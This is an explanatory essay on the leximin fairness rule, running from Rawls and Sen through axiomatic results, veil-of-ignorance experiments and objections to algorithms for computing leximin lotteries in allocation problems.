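# Leximin: priority for the worst off in ethics, fair algorithms and AI alignment

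## What leximin is and where it came from

Leximin is a rule for ranking outcomes by how well people fare in them. The better of two outcomes is the one whose worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off people are equally well off, the rule compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on until it finds a difference. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the rule compares positions one at a time, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Economists and philosophers worked it out in the 1970s, in an argument about social justice. Computer scientists now use it to select citizens' assemblies, and they train some classifiers and language models with its simpler relative, maximin, which depends only on the worst-off position.

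Leximin compares two outcomes by listing the welfare numbers in each from lowest to highest. At the first position where the lists differ, the outcome with the larger number is better. If the lists are identical, the outcomes are equally good. "Worst-off" refers to the lowest position in each list, so the worst-off person in one outcome may be the best-off in the other.

### Three outcomes, five rules

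Three people face three possible outcomes, A = (2, 5, 5), B = (2, 4, 9) and C = (3, 3, 3). Leximin and its main rivals rank these outcomes as follows.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 12 | 15 | 9 | B, A, C |
| Maximin (lowest number) | 2 | 2 | 3 | C, then A and B level |
| Leximin | 2, then 5 | 2, then 4 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Generalised Gini, weights 3, 2, 1 | 21 | 23 | 18 | B, A, C |
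| Generalised Gini, weights 100, 10, 1 | 255 | 249 | 333 | C, A, B |
| Prioritarian, sum of −1/u² | −0.330 | −0.325 | −0.333 | B, A, C |
| Prioritarian, sum of −1/u³ | −0.141 | −0.142 | −0.111 | C, A, B |

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so B comes first. Maximin ranks C first but treats A and B as tied. Leximin also ranks C first, then breaks the tie between A and B by comparing their second-lowest welfare levels. These are 5 in A and 4 in B, so A ranks above B regardless of the 9 at the top of B.

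Generalised Gini welfare is a weighted sum in which worse-off positions get larger weights. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) defines the family broadly enough to include the plain sum, with equal weights, and maximin, with all the weight on the lowest position. The weights 3, 2, 1 come from the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. *Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen, 1974) showed that, for a fixed total income, minimising this coefficient amounts to maximising a sum with weights n, n−1 and so on down to 1. These mild weights rank A, B and C in the same order as utilitarianism does. The steeper weights reproduce leximin's order, but only because the numbers in A, B and C are close together. Under those weights (2, 9, 100) scores 390 against C's 333, while leximin still ranks C higher.

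A prioritarian rule also adds up people's welfare, but it first converts each person's welfare by a function that rises more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. The value of a gain depends on the recipient's own level, not on anyone's rank. The functions in the table belong to a family that Arrow (1973) used in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* to connect the sum with maximin. As the exponent grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. At any finite exponent, though, enough small gains to better-off people will outweigh one loss at the bottom, whereas under leximin no number of such gains will.

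### From Rawls to Sen

Leximin grew out of the difference principle of the American philosopher John Rawls, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book first published in 1971, gives the example of entrepreneurs, who have better prospects than unskilled workers. This gap is justified only if narrowing it would leave the workers even worse off, perhaps because the hope of profit speeds up innovation. Rawls argued that people would choose this principle behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Economists came to call it maximin. Rawls avoided the name because it already referred to a rule for choice under great uncertainty and wrongly suggested that the case for the principle rests on extreme fear of risk.

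Maximin, taken literally, violates strong Pareto, the requirement that an outcome better for someone and worse for no one must rank higher. If one of the fives in A rises to 9, the result, (2, 5, 9), is better for one person and worse for nobody, yet maximin ranks it level with A. The economist Amartya Sen fixed this with a lexicographic version of the rule, published in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Sen, Rawls and Kenneth Arrow had taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard in 1968, and Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, reports that Rawls read the book's whole manuscript. Rawls cites a footnote in it as the source for what *A Theory of Justice* calls the "lexical difference principle". Sen introduced the shorter name "leximin", "for brevity, and not out of disrespect", in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* in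 1976.

Rawls did not expect the refinement to matter. He reasoned that when the better off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain to the worse off, so ties at the bottom will not arise and the simpler principle is enough. That is a guess about how the institutions of a whole society work together. No similar assumption holds when an official or an algorithm divides a fixed stock of things among a list of people, so the tie-breaking can affect who gets what.

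Economists dropped two features of Rawls's principle when they adopted it. One was that it ranks people by primary goods, the things any rational person is presumed to want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than by how satisfied they are. Sen treated the principle as one about welfare for much of the 1970s, then explained how much the difference matters in a Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979). Suppose a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any given income as someone else does. When a fixed sum is divided between the two, the utilitarian rule gives the disabled person less, leximin applied to welfare gives them more, and the difference principle gives them neither more nor less because of the disability. Leximin applied to welfare also gives more to people with expensive tastes, while the difference principle leaves them to pay for those tastes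 themselves. Arrow made the same point with a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be as safe as other people. If the haemophiliac and a healthy person have equal incomes, Rawls's measure counts them as equally well off unless health is added to the list of primary goods. But adding health would mean trading it off against wealth, which would bring back the difficulty of comparing people's welfare.

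Later uses of leximin also dropped Rawls's limits on scope. The difference principle applies to basic institutions, assessed by how representative people in the main social positions fare under them. Rawls explicitly excludes the case of someone allocating goods to needy people they know, and warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing a society. Likewise, anyone who applies leximin to a lottery, a budget or a machine-learning model is using a rule derived from Rawls's work, but cannot simply borrow his argument for it.

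### What one has to know about welfare

Every rule in the table assumes that one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Many economists of the period doubted this. On the view that Arrow described as fairly orthodox by 1973, the only evidence about a person's utility is what that person chooses, and choices reveal an order of preference but no magnitudes. Arrow had also proved that if comparisons between people are ruled out altogether, then under two mild conditions (strong Pareto is one) the only rule left is dictatorship, in which a single person's preferences settle everything.

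Level comparability is the assumption that we can say whether one person is better off than another. Unit comparability, in Sen's terms, is the ability to say whether one person gains more than another loses. Neither implies the other. Leximin and maximin require only level comparability, while the utilitarian rule requires only unit comparability.

We can test what information a rule needs by changing the numbers while preserving the facts it may use, then checking whether its ranking stays the same. For example, two people might face the outcomes (4, 4) and (1, 6).

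| Change to the numbers | First outcome | Second outcome | Utilitarian verdict | Leximin verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) | (1, 6) | first, 8 to 7 | first |
| Square every entry | (16, 16) | (1, 36) | second, 37 to 32 | first |
| Add 10 to the first person's entries | (14, 4) | (11, 6) | first, 18 to 17 | second |
| Multiply the first person's entries by 10 | (40, 4) | (10, 6) | first, 44 to 16 | second |

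Squaring keeps the order of all four numbers, so leximin's ranking stays the same. This holds for any increasing transformation applied to everyone alike, and d'Aspremont and Gevers define level comparability by this invariance. The ranking by sum does change, because squaring stretches gains at high levels more than gains at low levels.

Adding 10 to the first person's numbers doesn't affect the utilitarian ranking, since it raises both totals equally. But it changes leximin's ranking, because the first person, who was the worst off in the second outcome, is now better off than the other person in both. Rescaling one person's numbers can also change leximin's ranking. It can change the utilitarian ranking too. For example, multiplying the second person's original numbers by 10 makes the sums 44 and 61. Leximin therefore works with a crude scale, but only if the scale is the same for everyone.

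Prioritarian rules generally need more information than gaps or ranks provide. For example, the ordering given by the rule that sums −1/u³ depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every entry of A, B and C leaves all gaps and ranks unchanged, but changes that ordering from C, A, B to B, A, C.

### The axioms

Another way to understand a rule is to find a short list of requirements that only it meets. The main results of this kind come from d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. They imagine an observer who knows everyone's welfare in every possible state of society and must rank the states, whatever the welfare numbers are. Three requirements apply throughout: independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto and anonymity. Under independence, the ranking of two states depends only on how people fare in those two, and under anonymity,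 the ranking doesn't change if people swap places. It follows from the three requirements that the observer can ignore what the states are and who is who, and compare only sorted lists of welfare numbers. The utilitarian rule and leximin meet all three requirements, but maximin violates strong Pareto.

A fourth requirement, Hammond equity, singles out leximin. It goes back to the economist Peter Hammond and applies when two people disagree about which of two states is better, everyone else fares equally well in both, and one of these two people is worse off than the other in either state. Hammond equity favours the state that the worse-off person prefers, whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss. Hammond's own version required only that this state be ranked at least as good as the other, while the stricter version of d'Aspremont and Gevers requires that it be ranked better. Leximin is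 the only rule that satisfies the stricter version and the three fixed requirements.

Hammond equity covers conflicts between two people, but the rule it yields gives the worst-off position priority over everyone else combined. The running example shows how. Raising the second person in B = (2, 4, 9) to 5 and lowering the third to 5 gives A = (2, 5, 5). Raising the first person in A to 2.5 and lowering the second to 3 gives (2.5, 3, 5). Raising the first person again, to 3, and lowering the third to 3 gives C = (3, 3, 3). Each step sets one person against one other, and Hammond equity counts each as an improvement, so C must rank above A and A above B. Meanwhile, total welfare falls from 15 to 12, to 10.5, to 9. Between A and C, one person gains 1 and two people lose 2 each.

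With a million better-off people, the argument divides the gain at the bottom into a million parts and matches each part with one person's loss. The intermediate outcomes need not be achievable, as long as the observer can rank them. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, prove that whenever leximin ranks one list above another, a finite sequence of such two-person transfers, increases for single people and swaps of position leads from the worse list to the better one. Their version of the axiom lets the two people end up equally well off, as in the steps above. Under the stricter version, the transfer stops just short of equality and strong Pareto justifies the remaining gain. They assume that welfare varies continuously. On a scale with only a few categories, it may not be possible to divide the gain into enough parts.

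Sen explained in the Stanford lecture that, given independence and an unrestricted range of welfare numbers, giving a worse-off person priority over exactly one better-off person entails the full leximin rule. Under those conditions, one can't accept the two-person rule and still let numbers count when many stand to lose. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) showed more generally that a standard of equity that governs all two-person conflicts carries over to every choice. Leximin ranks (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1) because its ranking doesn't depend on how much people gain or lose, and it doesn't depend on how many lose either.

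Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject a premise, most likely the one that looks most innocent, which is that a conflict between two people should be resolved the same way whoever else is around. Sen thought the case for leximin was strongest in a society of two, and that its least acceptable feature came from the move from two people to many. The step from (2, 5, 5) to (2.5, 3, 5) narrows the gap between the first two people but opens one between the second and the third, who had been equal. In a society of two, narrowing the gap can't open another one.

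The theorem about Hammond equity makes no assumption about measurement. An observer who accepts the axiom must disregard the size of everyone's gains and losses, even if they know it perfectly. d'Aspremont and Gevers also asked what follows from the information alone, keeping the three fixed requirements but leaving equity out.

If gains can be compared between people but levels can't, the utilitarian rule follows. Take (4, 4) and (1, 7), which have the same sum. Because levels can't be compared, we can subtract 1 from the first person's entries and 4 from the second's without changing the ranking, which leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). These differ only in who gets what, so by anonymity they are equally good, and therefore (4, 4) and (1, 7) are too. Strong Pareto ranks (1, 7) above (1, 6), so (4, 4) also ranks above (1, 6), as the utilitarian rule says. Repeated subtraction extends the proof to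 longer lists.

If levels are comparable and gains are not, separability is also needed. It requires that people whose welfare is the same in every state being compared not affect the ranking. Not every reasonable rule satisfies it. Suppose a Gini rule gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to three people's welfare, from lowest to highest, and the options give two of them (1, 20) or (5, 13). If the third person has welfare 0 either way, the second option scores higher, 23 to 22. If that person has 30 either way, the first ranks higher, 73 to 71.

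Given separability, suppose a worse-off person would rise from 1 to 2 while a better-off person falls from 9 to 3. Stretching the scale in the same way for both people can turn this into a rise from 1 to 7 against a fall from 9 to 8. An observer who knows only the order of the levels cannot distinguish the two cases, so must decide them the same way. Either the worse-off person therefore wins every conflict of this form, or the better-off person does. (They cannot always tie, because a slightly smaller gain for the worse-off person would then also have to tie, and strong Pareto forbids that.) The second possibility leads to leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best off, so excluding leximax leaves only leximin.

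Level comparability forces a choice between two extremes, and a minimal equity condition decides between them, so level comparability itself does not favour the worse off. Leximin might seem suited to people who know little about welfare, and Arrow did say that Rawls's approach requires less knowledge. But d'Aspremont and Gevers thought this saving in information was illusory once an observer compares people at all, and that the natural assumption is that both levels and gains are comparable. In that case the observer can use either leximin or the utilitarian rule, and has to choose between them on moral grounds.

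### Why no single score represents leximin

Leximin is also discontinuous, which matters to anyone who wants to optimise it. A ranking is continuous if a verdict that holds all along a converging sequence of outcomes never reverses in the limit. Under leximin, (1 + 1/k, 2) beats (1, 9) for every k = 1, 2, 3, ..., because its lowest number is above 1. But as k grows, the first outcome approaches (1, 2), which ties with (1, 9) on the lowest number and loses on the highest. An arbitrarily small measurement error can therefore determine whether the 9 decides the comparison or has no effect on it.

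Leximin also cannot be expressed as a formula that gives each outcome a single number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose such a formula existed. For every real number r, leximin ranks (r, r+2) above (r, r+1), so the scores of those two outcomes would be the ends of an interval on the number line. For any larger number s, both (s, s+1) and (s, s+2) rank above (r, r+2), so the intervals for different values of r would never overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

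Maximin avoids this problem because the lowest number is itself a continuous score, but maximin violates strong Pareto. Leximin can also be represented by scores when the list of outcomes is finite, as the weights 100, 10 and 1 showed for A, B and C. But the right weights depend on the list, so methods of computing leximin usually work on one position at a time.

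## Should the worst off have absolute priority?

Hammond equity yields leximin, but it assumes that the sizes of gains and losses don't matter when a worse-off and a better-off person are in conflict, which is exactly what a critic disputes. Rawls starts from the more basic question of what people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

Suppose the members of a society must agree on principles for its institutions. Each cares about their own interests, but none knows their own social position, wealth or talents. Nobody can choose principles that favor their own position, so the agreement has some claim to be fair. The economist John Harsanyi used a version of this idea in 1953, before Rawls did. The two disagreed about what the choosers may assume about their chances of occupying each position.

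Rawls assumes that people choosing behind the veil of ignorance have no evidence about how likely they are to land in any position, that their whole lives are at stake, and that some positions might be intolerable. Under those conditions, he argued, it is reasonable to make the worst position as good as possible. Of the outcomes compared earlier, A = (2, 5, 5), B = (2, 4, 9) and C = (3, 3, 3), they would choose C, because its worst position is 3 rather than 2.

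In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) instead gave each chooser an equal chance, 1/n in a society of n people, of being any given member. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which here is the sum of each person's utility multiplied by 1/n, or the average. A, B and C average 4, 5 and 3, so the choosers take B. When the size of the population is fixed, the highest average is also the highest total, so choosers behind the veil arrive at the utilitarian rule.

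Harsanyi thought that people who refuse to use probabilities end up using them anyway. Suppose someone can choose, for free, between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Their choice shows whether they put the chance of a win above or below one half. Preferring C to B also implies a probability. If a chooser divides the remaining probability evenly between B's other two positions, C has the higher expected value only when the chance of being worst off exceeds 7/9. As the 9 in B grows, that threshold approaches 1, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such a pessimistic guess.

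The utilities in Harsanyi's argument already reflect caution, as Arrow noted, because they come from people's choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between $40,000 for certain and an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, the utility of $40,000 is halfway between the utilities of $100,000 and nothing. A Rawlsian who replied that the choosers are just being cautious would therefore be counting caution twice. Rawls's denial that the choosers can use probabilities is harder to dismiss. Arrow called it an unresolved controversy whether probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty.

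Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a rule for individual choice. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires turning the job down, however unlikely a crash may be, and would also rule out ever crossing a street.

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute to the continuity axiom, which the plane example illustrates. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome is worth taking for the sake of a good one. Daskal thinks a Rawlsian's most natural response is to reject continuity, but that this fails to defend the difference principle. Rejecting continuity makes most sense if there is a threshold below which life is so bad that no chance of a gain elsewhere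 can compensate. Such a threshold is a reason to guarantee everyone a life above it, but not to keep raising the lowest position after that.

*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) gives reasons for the difference principle that do not depend on maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. So the plane example damages one argument for the difference principle without showing that the principle is wrong. Harsanyi aimed his other examples at the principle itself.

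Harsanyi imagined a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi held that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate. Leximin need not agree, because it compares outcomes and not the patients' condition beforehand. Suppose that either patient will die now without the drug, and that only future years count. The two patients might then get 0 and 30 years if the doctor treats the healthy one, and 0 and 0.5 years if the doctor treats the other, so leximin favours the healthy patient and maximin is indifferent. If whole lives count and the cancer patient has had the worse life so far, leximin can favour the cancer patient.

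Another example avoids this ambiguity. A surplus can pay either for lessons in higher mathematics for a gifted person who longs for them, or for training that would bring a person with a severe intellectual disability a minor satisfaction, such as learning to tie their shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so leximin requires the training, no matter how small its benefit is compared with that of the lessons.

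Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for basic institutions and not for how a doctor treats patients or a university its students. Harsanyi answered that scale is irrelevant to his examples, because a society deciding which several hundred thousand patients to put first faces the same conflict. This only partly answers Rawls, whose distinction is about the kind of decision as well as the number of people. But Harsanyi's other case, saving for future generations, is clearly institutional. If technology makes each generation richer than the last, saving moves resources from poorer people to richer ones, so the difference principle would rule out any net saving. Rawls saw this and made an exception by assuming that the choosers care about their descendants.

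### What people choose behind a veil

Experiments can show whether real people find Rawls's or Harsanyi's conclusion attractive, though the answer depends heavily on the options offered. They can't settle who was right, because Rawls and Harsanyi were arguing about ideally rational choosers.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports the best-known experiments, which used groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, the students read about four principles, passed a test on them and practised on problems like the one below, earning $1 for every $10,000 of income. Each group then discussed the principles, to which students could add their own, and tried to agree unanimously on one. The students knew that the experimenters would pick an income distribution that fit the group's chosen principle and assign each student a place in it at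 random.

| Option | Distribution it selects in the sample problem (thousands of dollars, lowest class to highest) |
|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest income (the floor) | 15, 16, 19, 20, 21 |
| Maximise the average | 12, 13, 24, 27, 32 |
| Maximise the average, with a floor of, say, $14,000 | 14, 16, 21, 24, 31 |
| Maximise the average, with a gap between richest and poorest of at most, say, $15,000 | 13, 17, 20, 22, 28 |

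Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the floor and ten chose to maximise the average. About three-quarters chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor. North American groups typically set the floor a little above $10,000, roughly the poverty line. In the discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve but wanted to preserve the incentive to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared this attitude to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they don't try to make the worst outcome as good as possible regardless of what they give up.

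The result counts against leximin, with some reservations. The booklet's version of the first option included a condition that nobody's income could rise unless the poorest people's did too. Leximin has no such condition, so the students were rejecting a harsher principle than leximin. Still, the two principles select the same distribution in the sample problem, and they do so whenever a single distribution has the highest floor. The stakes were also small. The floors in the sample problem differ by at most $3,000, or 30 cents in pay, and even in versions where students could lose part of a $40 credit, nobody's life prospects were at risk. A random draw also decided who got which income. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment to groups of AI agents, calls this a "probabilistic veil of ignorance". That is closer to Harsanyi's veil than to Rawls's,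 which makes it more striking that so few groups maximised the average.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, found much more support for helping the worst off, but they offered only two options. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on fields of unequal density. The other three members were bots, though in all but one study participants believed they were people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping on the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who started out most disadvantaged. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others afterwards.

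In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In the fourth, they were 4.5 times as high, even though participants knew that the others were bots. The effect was not significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but still showed the results of each in bar charts. Part of the effect may therefore depend on how the options are worded.

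Participants then learned of a new, randomly assigned field and said which principle they would choose next. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2%. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

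Weidinger and colleagues call the second option prioritarian and also describe it as maximising the minimum outcome. In the version played in real time, the assistant mainly helped the two worse-placed members of the group. Supporters of leximin, a prioritarian rule or a guaranteed floor could all have chosen this option, so its popularity is not evidence for absolute priority. Weidinger and colleagues propose testing mixed principles that combine a guaranteed return for the worst off with maximisation.

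Other experiments have produced differing results. Bruner (2018), in *Decisions behind the veil*, added Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to the options and found wide support for both it and utilitarianism, with utilitarianism taking precedence. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) compared choices between distributions of wealth with choices between investment portfolios that gave the chooser exactly the same prospects. If people behind a veil thought only about their own prospects, the two choices would match. Instead, people fell into clusters with different social preferences, which were independent of their attitudes to risk. Self-interest under uncertainty, the starting point for both Rawls and Harsanyi, therefore seems to describe poorly how people choose behind a veil. A veil also does not always bring people closer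 to agreement. *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, which reports an experiment at the Swiss university UniDistance, found that prompting people to state their moral views behind a veil made their choices less selfish but more polarised.

### Levelling down

A common complaint about equality is that it favours levelling down, which means making better-off people worse off when nobody gains. This is a problem for what Derek Parfit called telic egalitarianism, which *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill, 2008) describes as the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. For example, changing three people's welfare levels from (3, 5, 9) to (3, 3, 3) removes all the inequality. Telic egalitarians can still oppose this change overall if they also care about total welfare, but they have to say that (3, 3, 3) is better in one respect, even though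 it is better for nobody.

Leximin avoids the levelling-down problem. It places no value on equality as such, and it ranks (3, 5, 9) above (3, 3, 3) because the second worst off person has 5 rather than 3. Maximin is indifferent between the two, so it doesn't recommend levelling down but gives no reason to avoid it.

O'Neill argues that the telic view is not the best form of egalitarianism anyway, and that inequality is bad because it stigmatises people, lets some dominate others, weakens self-respect and damages social relations. Leximin can account for these harms if the welfare numbers include them. For example, a wide income gap might lower the poorest person's welfare by weakening their self-respect, in which case narrowing the gap would raise their welfare. If the numbers measure only income, leximin will not count that gain.

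Although leximin never levels down for nothing, it will do so for very little. It ranks (3.01, 3.01, 3.01) above (3, 5, 9).

### One person against millions

Suppose one person has a welfare of 1 and a million people have 9. Leximin would raise the one person to 1.001 even if this reduced everyone else to 2. Arrow gave the example of medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. The people who lose out can also be badly off to begin with. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, imagine a large population in which everyone is badly off. Leximin would give the very worst off a tiny benefit rather than give an enormous one to any number of people who are slightly better off.

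Rawls answered that such choices won't arise in practice, because in a just society better prospects for the advantaged continually improve the position of the worst off. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. And if everyone's welfare did rise together, maximin and the utilitarian rule would recommend the same policies, so there would be no reason to argue about which rule to use.

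Yet adding up everyone's gains and losses also seems wrong in some cases. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether we should spare one person an hour of extremely painful electric shocks if this means that several million people miss fifteen minutes of World Cup coverage. Scanlon thinks we should, and many people would agree. A natural response is to look for a rule that doesn't let trivial interests outweigh those of the worst off, but also doesn't sacrifice everyone else to give the worst off a trivial gain.

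Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009), in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, show how hard it is to find one. No ranking of outcomes can satisfy all five of these conditions:

1. Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, it is better.
2. Acyclicity: the ranking never goes round in a circle.
3. Replication invariance: replacing each person with the same number of copies leaves the ranking unchanged.
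4. Minimal non-aggregative priority: for any gain to a worst-off person, there is some loss so small that imposing it on all the best-off people is worthwhile, however many of them there are. (They must remain the best off.)
5. Minimal aggregation: a loss to one person is worthwhile if it is small enough and everyone else gains enough.

A numerical example shows how the conditions clash. Suppose the gain in the fifth condition is large enough to make (0.9, 15) better than (1, 10). By replication invariance, 600 people at 0.9 and 600 at 15 is then better than 600 at 1 and 600 at 10. Suppose also that raising one of the worst off by 0.05 is an improvement even if each of the best off loses 0.01, however many there are. Repeating this change for each of the 600 worst off leaves 600 people at 0.95 and 600 at 9, which must be better than the starting point. But everyone is better off with 600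 at 1 and 600 at 10, which ranked below the starting point, so the ranking is circular. If the acceptable loss is smaller than 0.01, a larger population produces the same result.

Leximin avoids the conflict by violating minimal aggregation. It ranks (1, 10) above (0.9, 15), and would do so even if the 15 were a billion. The utilitarian rule violates minimal non-aggregative priority, because 600 losses of 0.01 add up to 6, far more than a gain of 0.05. All prioritarian rules violate it too, because they give the worst off only finite extra weight.

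The geometric Gini rule satisfies both the priority condition and the aggregation condition. It is a generalised Gini welfare function in which the best-off position has a weight of 1 and the weight doubles at each step down. The lowest position therefore always outweighs all the others combined, but its weight is finite. The rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. The order reverses if everyone is duplicated, since (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66. The rule could therefore favour one policy in each of two identical towns but favour another once the towns merged. The bottom half of the population has two-thirds of the total weight when there are two people, four-fifths when there are four and more than 99.9% when there are twenty. In a large society, this compromise would often be hard to distinguish from absolute priority for the bottom half.

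One could object that the priority condition is too strong when even the worst off are very rich, or when the best off are poor. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that this might be a reason to weaken the condition, but show that the impossibility still holds when the condition is substantially weaker.

### The cost of giving finite priority

Nebel and Stefánsson show that a modest preference can commit a prioritarian rule to extreme verdicts, so choosing seemingly sensible weights may not avoid them. Suppose Bob has a welfare of 50 and Ann has 49.1, and we can raise either Ann to 50 or Bob to 51. Helping Ann seems reasonable, since the total is only 0.1 lower than if we helped Bob. But a prioritarian who would make the same choice at every level of welfare must also prefer two people at 50 to one at 42 and the other at any level, however high.

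The preference about Ann and Bob implies that each extra unit of welfare counts for less than nine-tenths as much as the one before it. If the last unit below 50 is worth 1, then all the units above 50, however many, are together worth less than 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which adds up to 9. The eight units from 42 to 50 are worth more than 11, because lower units count for more. So no gain above 50 can make up for a drop from 50 to 42. The same holds if half of a large population gains and the other half loses. If a unit is a year of very happy life, the rule would reject extending the lives of half the population beyond 50, even to thousands of years, when the other half would then live to 42 instead of 50.

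These verdicts are less extreme than leximin's, but Nebel and Stefánsson still find them implausible. They also show that a widely held family of egalitarian views faces even more forceful dilemmas. One can accept the verdicts, adopt the utilitarian rule or give up the aversion to small inequalities, at least among people who are well off. The prioritarian rule that sums −1/u² takes the last option. It prefers (10, 10) to (9.1, 11), but when Ann and Bob are both much better off, it prefers (49.1, 51) to (50, 50).

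## Computing leximin, and its use in lotteries and allocations

Most practical uses of leximin involve sharing something scarce among particular people. Organisers use it to select citizens' assemblies, and researchers have applied it to allocating kidneys, classrooms and public budgets. A lottery often decides who gets what, and in those cases leximin compares people's chances.

### One position at a time

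When there are only a few outcomes, we can apply leximin by comparing them directly. When there are too many to list, we find the best one by solving a series of optimisation problems. We first maximise the lowest value, then maximise the second-lowest while keeping the lowest at its maximum, and so on.

Suppose a panel needs one member from each of three districts, which have one, two and three volunteers. There are six possible panels, and a lottery over them gives each volunteer a selection probability. The only volunteer in the smallest district always serves. In the largest district three people share one seat, so the lowest chance can't exceed 1/3. Maximin only maximizes this lowest chance, so it allows chances of 1/3 and 2/3 for the two volunteers in the middle district. Leximin also raises the lower of those two chances as far as possible, which gives them 1/2 each.

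For lotteries like this one, each step can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves well. The condition "the second-lowest value must be at least 1" is not linear, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) both satisfy it but the mixture halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), does not. Ogryczak and Śliwiński therefore worked with the lowest value, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest. The sum of the k lowest values is the maximum, over all numbers y, of ky minus the total of everyone's shortfalls below y. With chances of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 and k = 2, setting y = 1/3 gives 2/3, and no other y gives more. Linear constraints can express this formula with some extra variables.

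Leximin is much harder to compute for some problems than for others. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) lists divisible goods and network flows among the cases with efficient algorithms. Combinatorial auctions and the assignment of papers to referees are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. With indivisible goods, leximin can be much harder to compute than the utilitarian rule. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, we maximise total welfare by giving each item to whoever values it most. But making the worst-off person's value as high as possible, as leximin requires, is NP-hard.

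### Building a leximin lottery from a utilitarian solver

This difficulty largely disappears if the outcome can be chosen by lottery. Researchers used to design leximin lotteries one problem at a time, as Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah did for allocating unused classrooms to charter schools. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method. It needs only a solver that can take a weight for each person and find the single outcome with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

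The district example shows why such a solver helps. If each of the three volunteers in the largest district has a weight of 1/3 and everyone else has a weight of 0, the best weighted sum is 1/3, because every panel includes exactly one of the three. Under a lottery, the expected weighted sum is the average of their three chances, and it can't exceed the best panel's sum. So no lottery can give all three a chance above 1/3, which means the lowest chance can be at most 1/3.

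The method automates the search for such weights. Its linear program has a variable for every possible outcome, and there may be far too many outcomes to list (ten items can go to ten people in ten billion ways). Every linear program has a dual, a paired problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual has few variables but one constraint per outcome, requiring that the outcome's weighted sum not exceed 1. The utilitarian solver checks all these constraints at once by finding the outcome with the highest sum. If that outcome meets its constraint, so does every other. If it doesn't, the ellipsoid method uses the violated constraint to rule out part of the search space. Repeating this for each position produces a lottery over a manageable number of outcomes.

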